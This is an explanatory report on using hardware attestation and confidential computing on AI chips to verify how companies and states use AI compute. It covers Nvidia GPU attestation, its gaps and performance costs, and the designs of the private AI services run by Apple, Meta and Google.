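# Hardware attestation and on-chip measurement for verifying how AI compute is used

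## What does it mean for a chip to attest, and why apply this to AI?

In hardware attestation, a computer chip produces a signed report of what it is and what firmware and software it loaded, which someone can check remotely. (Firmware is the low-level software that controls a piece of hardware.) Cloud companies sell attestation to customers who want to process private data on machines they do not own. Since about 2023, AI policy researchers have wanted to use it to check what companies, and perhaps states, do with the chips that train and run AI models. Some also want chips to record how much computing they do, which is a separate and much less mature idea called on-chip metering.

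RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, applies the word "attestation" more loosely to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or transparency. Hardware attestation concerns which components a machine loaded, not any of these properties.

### From a hash to a signed report

In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who heads an industry body for this technology, explains the problem using an audience member named Phil. Bursell does not trust Phil to leave a program alone, so he asks Phil to run it in a protected part of Phil's computer. Phil says he has done so, but his answer is worthless to Bursell, who made the request because he does not trust Phil.

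In a similar case, an inspector takes Bursell's place as the verifier, and a firm takes Phil's as the prover. The firm claims that its server is running version 7 of a translation program, which the inspector has read and approved. A visit would not help much, because the server looks the same whatever it runs.

The inspector first needs an exact identifier for the program. A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string of fixed length (64 hexadecimal characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. In this field, the hash of a component is called its "measurement", a misleading term because it suggests a reading from a gauge. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022),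 a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term for the hash of a program, a configuration file or any similar item. The inspector hashes the approved copy of version 7 and keeps the result as a reference value.

The firm could compute and send the same hash whatever the server is running, so the hash has to come from the chip. A digital signature shows that it does. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a given message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, but cannot use that key to make a new one.

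The public key might belong to a laptop on the firm's desk, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a chip it made. In practice, the certificates form a chain. The manufacturer's top key signs the certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate for the chip's key. The inspector checks each signature up to the top key, which she obtained beforehand. Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without this chain, all anyone knows is that some key signed the hash.

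The chip's end of the chain is a secret key that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon, along with a little code in read-only memory that runs whenever the power comes on. Together these are the root of trust. Nothing on the machine checks them, so the inspector has to trust the manufacturer. Bartock and colleagues advise keeping the root of trust as small as possible. They also point out a tradeoff in its design, since an attacker can rewrite a root of trust made of firmware, but nobody, including the manufacturer, can repair one in permanent hardware.

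From there the machine starts up in stages, and measured boot is the practice of hashing each stage before it runs. The read-only code hashes the bootloader, the small program that finds and starts the operating system, and then hands over to it. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which in turn can hash the translation program. Each result goes into a protected register by a rule that mixes it with what the register already holds:

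R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A doctored bootloader could falsify everything recorded after it, but it could not remove the record of itself, because the read-only code hashed it before it ran.

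On an ordinary server, the software that manages the machine can read and write everything on it, so the firm's administrators can alter a program in memory after its start has been recorded. This limits the record's usefulness. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the computer that the hardware closes off even from that software, typically by encrypting its memory and decrypting the contents only inside the chip. A TEE that holds a whole virtual computer, with its own operating system, is called a confidential virtual machine. Because of this isolation, a hash taken at the start remains evidence of what is running later, although Gloria Z notes that an attacker who takes over the operating system inside the TEE could still swap files or settings after the launch.

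With these pieces the exchange itself is short.

1. The inspector picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The chip puts the nonce, its measurements and the versions of its firmware into a report and signs the report.
3. The firm passes the report on, with the certificates.
4. The inspector checks the certificate chain, the signature, the nonce, and the measurements against her reference values.

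Without a nonce, the firm could run version 7 for one morning, save the report and send copies of it for years. The nonce prevents this, but Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document, that a matching nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the inspector chose the number. The measurements in the report may be much older. A server that started in March can sign a new report in September that still contains the hashes from March.

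Birkholz and colleagues also divide the job of checking between a verifier, who appraises the evidence, and a relying party, who acts on the result. A bank might buy the appraisal from a specialist and then decide for itself whether to open the connection. This division could matter politically when inspecting AI, because a state may accept the evidence but not accept a foreign company as the verifier.

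Chips that can do this are on sale. Server processors from Intel and AMD produce such reports for confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has its own identity key and signs its own report. The inspector can use a report to identify the software, but not to judge how good it is. If she missed a defect when she read version 7, the attestation she receives will still be valid.

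### Models, chips and FLOP

The AI models discussed here are large neural networks. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process that sets the weights. The developer's machines run examples through the network, compare its outputs with the desired ones, adjust every weight slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is using the trained weights to answer a request. In the running example, the translation program performs inference each time somebody submits a sentence.

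AI accelerators are chips that apply the same few arithmetic operations to many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for video games; Google makes its own kind, the TPU. Their work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ten thousand accelerators rated at 10^15 FLOP/s each have a combined speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, at which 10^25 FLOP would take about twelve days. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so they take longer.

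### Why compute became something to verify

Powerful models are hard for a regulator to track because their weights are files, which anyone who has them can copy or send across a border. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) summarizes the case earlier writers made for governing computing power. They argued that it is detectable, since large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, since governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable in FLOP. The excludability depends on the small number of firms that can make such chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken.

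Training compute also appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before building a model, whereas the model's abilities become known only afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, makes this point but also explains why compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Newer models also gain ability from computing at the time of use and from training data that other models generated, so the size of the main training run is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues still rate training compute the best measure available before release, and recommend using it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of danger.

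Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

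But the number comes from the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model meets or will meet the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and supplies both the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is right or whether the developer reported every relevant run. This may be tolerable for a domestic regulator. Tax authorities also start from what people declare, but they can demand the books and impose fines. Rival states have no such power over each other, so an agreement between them to limit training would need evidence that does not depend on the good faith of the inspected party.

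### How the two lines of work met

The technology was developed for commercial customers before researchers proposed using it to govern AI. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX offered little protected memory and required specially written software, which ruled out large AI workloads. Confidential virtual machines largely solved this, since ordinary programs run inside them with few changes. When Bartock and colleagues catalogued the field in May 2022, the products in their appendices came from Intel, AMD, Arm, Cisco and IBM. Nvidia then brought confidential computing to the H100. Meanwhile, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips keep records from which inspectors could check a training run, and several proposals in 2024 were for chips with built-in governance functions, some with licences that expire. Ansari complains that policy researchers and lawyers wrote nearly all of this literature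 without engaging with the engineering. That is harsh on Shavit, whose scheme is technical, but many proposals do invoke "on-chip" controls loosely. New chips would also take years to develop and deploy. One estimate that Ansari cites is 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread. Attestation, by contrast, already existed and had paying customers. Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, bases the case for attestation on the fact that companies have to solve many of the same problems anyway to sell private AI services.

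### What a verifier wants from a declaration

Most verification schemes, like nuclear inspection, start with a declaration. Suppose the firm has grown and now owns a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. It declares that the GPUs only run inference with a listed set of models, and it keeps a log in which each entry records the time, server, model, input and output, with hashes in place of confidential data. Gloria Z sets out three requirements for such a declaration. They are useful for assessing any hardware mechanism, because a mechanism can do well on one requirement and contribute nothing to another.

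*Accuracy* means that the log's entries are true, so the server ran the model listed and the job took as much computing as the firm declared. The main risk is overstatement. If a job needed one hour and the log shows five, the firm has four hours of computing to use for something else.

*Obedience to the rule* means that the rule permits the work actually done. For example, the model is on the approved list and every request passed through the required safety filter. An accurate log may still record violations. Each entry must include enough detail for the inspector to tell whether the work was permitted, and somebody must examine the software, because a filter's hash is not evidence that the filter works.

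*Completeness* means that nothing is missing from the log, or more realistically that the inspector can put an upper limit on what is missing. Computing can go unlogged on chips the firm never declared, or on declared chips that spend part of their time on undeclared work. Erben and colleagues likewise treat checking a declared amount and finding undeclared runs as separate problems.

Attestation as sold today mainly helps verify accuracy, and also obedience once someone has reviewed the code. It does little to verify completeness, because the firm can run a different program in a second confidential virtual machine alongside the one that runs version 7. The hardware isolates the two machines, so the first will go on producing valid reports. Gloria Z finds several partial ideas for closing this gap but no settled design. Even one per cent of the 10,000 GPUs, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would give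 an undeclared run 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, the run would reach 10^24 FLOP, the stricter limit in a treaty that MIRI has drafted, in a little under four months.

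## How does an AI chip prove what firmware and settings it is running?

In the firm's data centre, the translation program starts on the server's CPU, but nearly all of its arithmetic happens on a GPU. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, control processors and firmware, and the CPU's report does not cover it. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, signs its own report in a mode called GPU confidential computing, which extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU.

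Nvidia has published overviews and patents but no full specification, and most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how the system works by adding tracing to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepting traffic to the GPU, and comparing the results with the patents. They tested one H100 assigned to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. Parts of their account are still inference. For instance, an Nvidia talk and the patents disagree about which of the GPU's security processors handles attestation.

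### Starting the chip

An H100 has several small control processors beside its thousands of arithmetic units. Three matter here: the Foundation Security Processor, which starts first; the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip; and SEC2, a secure processor Nvidia designed for the confidential mode.

Besides measured boot, the H100 uses secure boot, which stops firmware from starting at all unless it carries a valid signature from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues give this sequence:

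1. Code in the Foundation Security Processor's read-only memory checks the signature on that processor's firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks it as well.
2. Nvidia's driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, sends over the first part of the System Processor's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature and lets this part run.
3. The first part copies the main management firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
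4. SEC2 starts. An Nvidia engineer wrote on the company's forum that the System Processor starts it, but this happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not watch.

Some of the GPU's firmware comes as files with each driver release, and the machine's owner handles those files. Signatures prevent the owner from substituting different firmware. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

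The confidential mode is set in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect only at a reset. Once it is on, a firewall blocks the host machine from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of the GPU's control registers, the addresses software uses to configure the chip. To test this, Gu and colleagues read all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's register space. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 1,042 returned another value. Nvidia has not documented what all of these are for, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so.

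The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect the different kinds of traffic between them. This traffic crosses PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, which the machine's owner can tap. Gu and colleagues found gaps in the encryption, mostly in the data that coordinates the transfers.

### Two keys and five certificates

The H100's root of trust contains a secret key called the device identity key. Nvidia burns a different one into each chip's fuses during manufacture. At startup, the chip combines this key with measurements of certain firmware to compute a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so a signature made with that key is some evidence of what the chip loaded. In this exchange, the device identity key signs only a certificate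 for the attestation key.

A verifier program, normally running inside the confidential virtual machine, now collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key, and the device identity certificate, which identifies this particular chip as Nvidia's. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the Nvidia authority that provisioned the chip, to the chip model, and to Nvidia's root authority. The verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own stored copy, because a tampered driver could supply a fake root certificate and a chain of certificates to match.

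After checking the signatures up to the root, the verifier queries an online Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for example because someone extracted a key. The standard procedure therefore depends on a current response from Nvidia, which is awkward if the inspected site has no outside connection or one of the parties distrusts an American company.

### Checking the report

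If the chain is sound, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature against the attestation certificate. The report contains 64 records, each holding the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with its size and format. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics board.

The verifier uses these version numbers to fetch two files of reference values from Nvidia. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks. It then compares the records in the report with the values the files allow. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to "ready" and give it work.

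The inspector can verify less here than with version 7 of the translation program, which she could read and hash herself. She gets the GPU's hashes from Nvidia and cannot read most of the code they were computed from. If the hashes match, she knows that the chip loaded a release Nvidia has published, but she still has to trust Nvidia about what that release does.

### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's

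The GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU, so the inspector also needs a report from the CPU. The CPU must support a TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. It signs a measurement of the virtual machine taken at launch. Nvidia's remote attestation service checks this measurement and the GPU's report as one bundle, according to the company's July 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Once the bundle passes, the owner of a model can give the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model's weights.

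In the procedure that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU. A remote inspector must first confirm that this program is genuine, and she relies on the CPU's report to do so. An error on the CPU side therefore makes the GPU result unreliable too. The virtual machine also has full control over the GPU's configuration, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine controls both. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the attestation to be believable, includes the CPU and its firmware, the virtual machine's operating system, Nvidia's driver, and the GPU and its firmware.

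Two valid reports might also come from different servers. A dishonest firm could show the inspector a genuine virtual machine on one server and forward her request for a GPU report to a genuine H100 on another. The encrypted session between driver and GPU makes this harder, since only the GPU at the other end has the matching keys. But Nvidia does not treat the general problem as solved. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, list the challenges the company has faced in the abstract of a conference talk, and one is binding separate components into a single trusted system to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

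### What a valid report establishes

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip, whose certificates Nvidia had not revoked, started in a known mode with firmware on Nvidia's list. The CPU's report identifies the virtual machine that launched on the server.

Both reports describe the chip as it was when it started. In its blog post, Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, with no further check as individual requests come in. This is less of a weakness for the firmware, which cannot change until the chip is reset. But the firm can reset a GPU whenever it likes. It could attest in the morning, then restart the chip in the ordinary mode at noon and use it for something else all afternoon, without making the morning's report false. An inspector would have to ask for new reports at intervals or find some way to learn of resets.

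The report also does not describe the computation that follows. The firm loads its model and GPU programs after the check, so the 64 records cannot include them. A GPU could produce the same valid report whether it is translating sentences, training a new model or idle. Nvidia tells customers on its product page that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". Nvidia is referring to compliance with privacy rules, but the statement applies equally to an AI inspection.

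Confidential computing mode also removes some information that an inspector might want. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that Nvidia's profiling tool stops tracing GPU programs when the mode is on, and that the usual GPU timers become unreliable. Nvidia restricts both on purpose because detailed timings could leak the data of a customer, such as a bank renting the GPU. The restrictions also make it harder for an inspector to find out how hard the GPU has been working.

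### From one GPU to a rack

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so several have to work together and exchange data constantly. Nvidia's fast link for this is NVLink. On Hopper, the first software releases allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several but encrypts only the traffic over PCIe. Gu and colleagues report, from a company presentation, that Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

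The H100 does not encrypt its on-package memory either, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a reason why a CPU's TEE gives stricter protection than the H100's. The firewall still keeps host software out of that memory, which leaves physical probing. Nvidia excludes probing from the threats it promises to resist, and Gu and colleagues consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An exposed link between GPUs is the more practical worry, because someone who could alter the traffic on it could change the computation without changing any hash in the report.

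Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink, and Nvidia supports this for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs in one server. It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its on-package memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, but they could not rent a Blackwell chip in confidential mode to test this. Asad and Grunseid also say so in their introduction, but their detailed list of what the system encrypts includes only the links and the command channel. An inspector should not assume the memory is encrypted until Nvidia or a tester confirms it.

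The eight-GPU limit matters because Nvidia also sells Blackwell in racks of 72 GPUs. Those racks use Nvidia's Grace CPU, and Nvidia's description of the newer Rubin platform lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. These racks therefore cannot run a confidential virtual machine on their own CPUs, although the Blackwell generation of GPUs supports confidential computing.

Nvidia markets the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, as the first trusted execution environment (TEE) to span a whole rack. The Vera CPU supports confidential computing, and the TEE also covers the links between the chips. These are Nvidia's claims about a new product, and nobody has yet independently examined Rubin as Gu and colleagues did the H100.

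Nvidia also advertises a "confidential bare-metal" option, in which an AI company runs its models on dedicated machines that are not divided into virtual ones. The company operates and verifies the environment itself and keeps the infrastructure owner out. An inspector checking the AI company can't rely on the company's own verification. She could still use the hardware's signatures, but the reports would have to go to her as well as to the company.

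### Clusters of many racks

Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs at once. The firm's 10,000 GPUs would form 1,250 protected groups of eight on Blackwell, or 139 racks on Vera Rubin. The inspector would need a valid report from every group and evidence that the groups exchange data only with one another.

There is little public documentation on attesting systems that span multiple servers. Nertney and Gilson say that attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system is difficult and mention a "multi-node solution" from Nvidia, but their abstract does not explain how it works. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe single servers.

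In an ordinary cluster, a network card reads data directly from one GPU's memory and sends it to a GPU in another machine, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that the confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across to the other machine's CPU, and then to the other GPU. On the way it passes through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both CPU and GPU can reach and where data must stay encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement on H100s of about 3 gigabytes per second between machines with the confidential mode, compared with 40 without it. Training is especially sensitive to this slowdown because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step.

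A standard called TDISP should eventually make bounce buffers unnecessary. It lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device such as a GPU or network card as trusted. The device can then read the machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted link. Both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers in the driver release that Gu and colleagues consulted, and the first supporting code entered Linux only in February 2026. For now, attested confidential computing works on single servers and Nvidia offers it for a rack, but the main public evidence of it for a large training cluster is an announcement.

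### What the protection costs

A firm will resist any inspection scheme that makes its chips much slower. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, ran the most detailed tests of this slowdown on Blackwell, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine and disks, once with the confidential mode and Intel's protected virtual machine and once without. They did not test whether the protection holds, how long attestation takes, or what happens between servers.

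| Test | Workload | Cost of the confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard software | Inference, 8-billion-weight model | 34 to 39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, patched software | Inference, 72-billion-weight model | Under 1% in most runs, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, patched software | Inference, 229-billion-weight model, long answers | About 3% less output |
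| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, patched software | Same model, short answers | 14% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training, two models in 16-bit or tuned settings | 11 to 13% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |
| Nvidia, B300s, patched software | Inference, 397-billion-weight model | 1 to 7.5% less output |
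| Chrapek and colleagues, one H100 | Inference, 7-billion-weight model | 4 to 8% less output |

The cost has two main sources, and neither is the arithmetic itself. One is the command channel. A CPU directs a GPU by sending it many small programs, called kernels, and in confidential mode each of these passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per kernel without the mode and 15.7 with it. They propose a simple formula for the time lost in producing one token, a word or part of a word:

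time lost per step ≈ kernels sent per step × 12 microseconds

In one run of a real model, the software sent about 185 kernels per step and the mode added 2.28 milliseconds, or about 12 microseconds per kernel, which fits the formula. The formula is less accurate on their own synthetic test, where 181 kernels took 2.64 milliseconds without the mode and 6.36 with it, a difference of about 20 microseconds per kernel. They advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum, which seems right.

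Software can remove most of this loss by recording the whole sequence of kernels and submitting it at once. In the synthetic test, this cut the penalty from 141 per cent to 4 per cent. The large losses on standard software have a related cause. The CPU normally fetches each finished token while the GPU works on the next one, but the confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread restores the overlap. The patches were not yet standard in the inference software that Asad and Grunseid tested, so a firm that switches the mode on without them may well see the 30 to 40 per cent loss.

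NVLink encryption causes the second slowdown, which better software cannot remove. It cut the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent. For the operation in which all GPUs combine their results, Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10 per cent, although the speeds they list, 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, imply nearly 16. The effect on a workload depends on how much of its time goes into communication. Training needs a lot of communication, but writing a long answer needs little, which is why the figures for inference are low. Asad and Grunseid's headline figure for training, 10 to 13 per cent, leaves out the run that used 8-bit arithmetic, which attracts developers because it is faster. All the training figures come from a single server. A run across many servers could lose far more because of the slow path between machines, but they do not estimate that loss.

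Nvidia's tests roughly agree with theirs on inference. Nvidia's headline claim is "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its own table shows losses of more than 5 per cent at several settings, and the company has an interest in reporting a low figure. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich came closest to an independent check, though Intel supported their work with money and equipment. They compared two types of rented machine, used one small model on one GPU, and did not measure training on a GPU. A slowdown of a few per cent for well-tuned inference looks credible because three groups with different interests arrived at similar numbers. The training figure comes from one vendor's tests.

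### Chips from other makers

Everything so far applies to recent Nvidia chips. Chrapek and colleagues note that Nvidia's older A100 does not have the confidential mode. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, and that the leading AI companies are spreading their work over more kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's accelerators alongside Nvidia's, and OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. A personal blog is weak evidence about Google's hardware, and this may have changed since. Either way, a developer with several kinds of chip can move work to whichever kind the inspector cannot check.

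AMD's SEV, which appears throughout the work on Nvidia's GPUs, is a feature of AMD's server CPUs, so its use there is not evidence that AMD's AI accelerators can attest. Researchers have built or proposed TEEs for a few other accelerators, though Gu and colleagues remark that the designers of these TEEs could usually change the hardware more freely than anyone outside Nvidia can change a GPU. Nvidia's certificates and reference values cover only Nvidia's products, so an agreement that also covered accelerators from AMD or Chinese manufacturers would need a root of trust in each maker's chips, a certificate chain for each maker, and published reference values that the other side would accept.

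## Can attestation show which model and which software ran?

The reports described so far identify the chips' firmware and a virtual machine at launch. The inspector also wants to know which translation program is running and which weights it uses, but a server may load both after the hardware takes its measurements. Companies that sell private AI services face the same problem because their users want to know what software will process their messages, and several of these companies have published their solutions.

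### From the virtual machine to the weights

The usual solution is to put the expected hash of each later component inside a component that the hardware has already measured. WhatsApp does this in Private Processing, a service that summarizes messages and suggests replies, running on AMD server processors and Nvidia H100s. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the company's design paper, gives the order of events:

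1. AMD's security processor hashes the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's start-up options and a small starter file system. The result is the launch digest.
2. The starter file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, and code in it checks that the two match.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report against Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if the check fails.
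4. Programs in the main file system check the hashes of whatever the machine loads next. This includes the inference program, the model's weights and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives with each request.

The processor itself measures only the items in step 1. Everything after that depends on software doing its checks properly.

The results of the later checks must be included in the signed report. AMD's report has a field that software in the virtual machine can fill before the chip signs, and Meta puts two hashes there. One covers evidence about the loaded components, together with the nonce from the user's phone. The other covers a public key that the virtual machine has just generated, whose private half stays inside the machine. The phone then checks that its encrypted connection uses this key.

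Without the second hash, somebody could pass the phone a genuine report from a protected machine while the encrypted connection ended at an ordinary server that copied every message. The binding would also help an inspector who sends test sentences over such a connection, because she would know that the translations came back through the machine that attested.

An attested program's answers may still come from a different model, because the program can forward requests to another computer. A small approved model could run on the attested machine while a large unapproved one elsewhere produces the answers. In WhatsApp's service, the machine that receives requests sends nothing to a machine that runs a model until that machine has provided an attestation. But when a question needs current information, the model can send up to five unencrypted web searches, of at most 100 characters each, from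 the protected machines to Meta's ordinary systems. An inspector would have to read the code to find such paths and decide whether they matter.

### Withholding the key to the weights

A company that runs its model on somebody else's servers can encrypt the weights stored there and withhold the key. In NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference design, a service called a key broker holds the key. The broker releases it only if the virtual machine's evidence passes a verifier's checks and the owner's policy allows the release. The broker also records each decision. Microsoft offers a similar function on Azure, called Secure Key Release.

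The protection covers only what the policy requires the broker to check. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an arrangement in which only a measured virtual machine can decrypt the data, but nobody measures the applications inside it. A broker using this arrangement can confirm that the right virtual machine requested the key, but not which program will use the weights.

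Key release protects a model's owner against the machine's operator. The translation firm is both, so it has an unencrypted copy of its weights and can load them wherever it likes. The method is more useful to a verifier when the owner and operator are separate parties.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a prototype for leasing a model to a borrower who runs it on their own servers but is not trusted with the weights. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, built it with the startup Mithril Security. The model runs in a TEE created with Intel's SGX. The owner receives records of how much the borrower uses the model and can shut it down remotely, and the borrower cannot remove either function. The institute suggested that the United States might lease advanced models to allies in this way.

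The prototype ran on CPUs, and the institute acknowledged that it was too slow and too vulnerable to known hardware attacks to deploy in that form. The two organizations also published a demonstration of verifiable training. Private AI services have since run attested inference on GPUs, but they are designed to protect users' data, so they do not test whether a determined borrower could defeat a remote limit or off-switch.

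### Source code, builds and logs

The firm can give the inspector a program file that matches the hash in a report, but the file consists of machine instructions, which are slow and difficult to read. The programmers' source code is easier to read, but if she reads that instead, she has to establish that it produced the file.

A reproducible build lets the inspector check that a program came from a given source. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so she can compile it herself and compare hashes. Gloria Z explains that this requires fixing the exact version of every compiler, library and script, and that most software does not achieve it, because compiled files tend to include small details of the machine that built them. A common substitute is a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source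 to the result. The inspector then has to trust the builder, which she may be unwilling to do if it belongs to the firm or to a company in a rival state.

The firm could also cheat by showing the inspector one release and running a different one for selected customers, with a valid report from each machine. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list of the hashes of all releases, and the firm can add entries but not remove them. The customers' software refuses to connect to a machine whose reported hash is missing from the list. The firm can still run a bad release, but doing so leaves a public record that researchers may later investigate.

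How well this works depends on how the log is built. Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets anyone check that the log still contains all its earlier entries. With a plain list, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps it not to remove or change entries.

### What outsiders can check in four services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple promises to publish the program files for each release within 90 days of logging it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download a release, start it in a virtual machine and run demonstration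 models on it. The company offers up to $100,000 to anyone who runs unattested code from a privileged position in the network.

Outsiders can therefore examine the actual programs, but they cannot rebuild a whole release from source, because Apple publishes source code only for selected parts, including those that create and check attestations. They also cannot see how Apple prepares the servers, which includes photographing the components, sealing the machines and certifying their keys. For this they rely on an accounting firm. In Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), Ernst & Young examines the company's claims about its controls over this process from May 2025 to April 2026.

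The original Private Cloud Compute service uses Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that, for components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This is a useful precedent for inspection because one dishonest or compromised vendor should not be able to falsify the attestation alone. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it too. Apple said at the time that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow.

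WhatsApp's users rely on a log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps for Meta. Cloudflare numbers and signs each entry, but Meta acknowledges in a footnote that the log has no Merkle tree. Meta makes its program files available to "eligible researchers" and keeps its models and system prompts private. It logs hashes of the private items, so an outsider can tell that Meta has changed its model but not how. Users can also turn on a report of their own requests and give it to an expert to check. The report contains the attestation, the certificates and Cloudflare's signature.

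In Google's Private AI Compute, the user's phone does not check the server's attestation itself and has to trust that Google's own systems have done so. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google and describe it in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). The phone holds a fixed public key and uses it to encrypt its data. The matching private key sits in a Google key store, which will use it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, Google's central control system. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

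This protects users against a rogue employee. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google as an organization could still expose the data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a false token. They consider this risk unavoidable because Google also builds the TPUs that run the models. Their review took 100 person-days but did not cover the underlying AMD-based confidential computing platform. Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger, and as of November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence as well.

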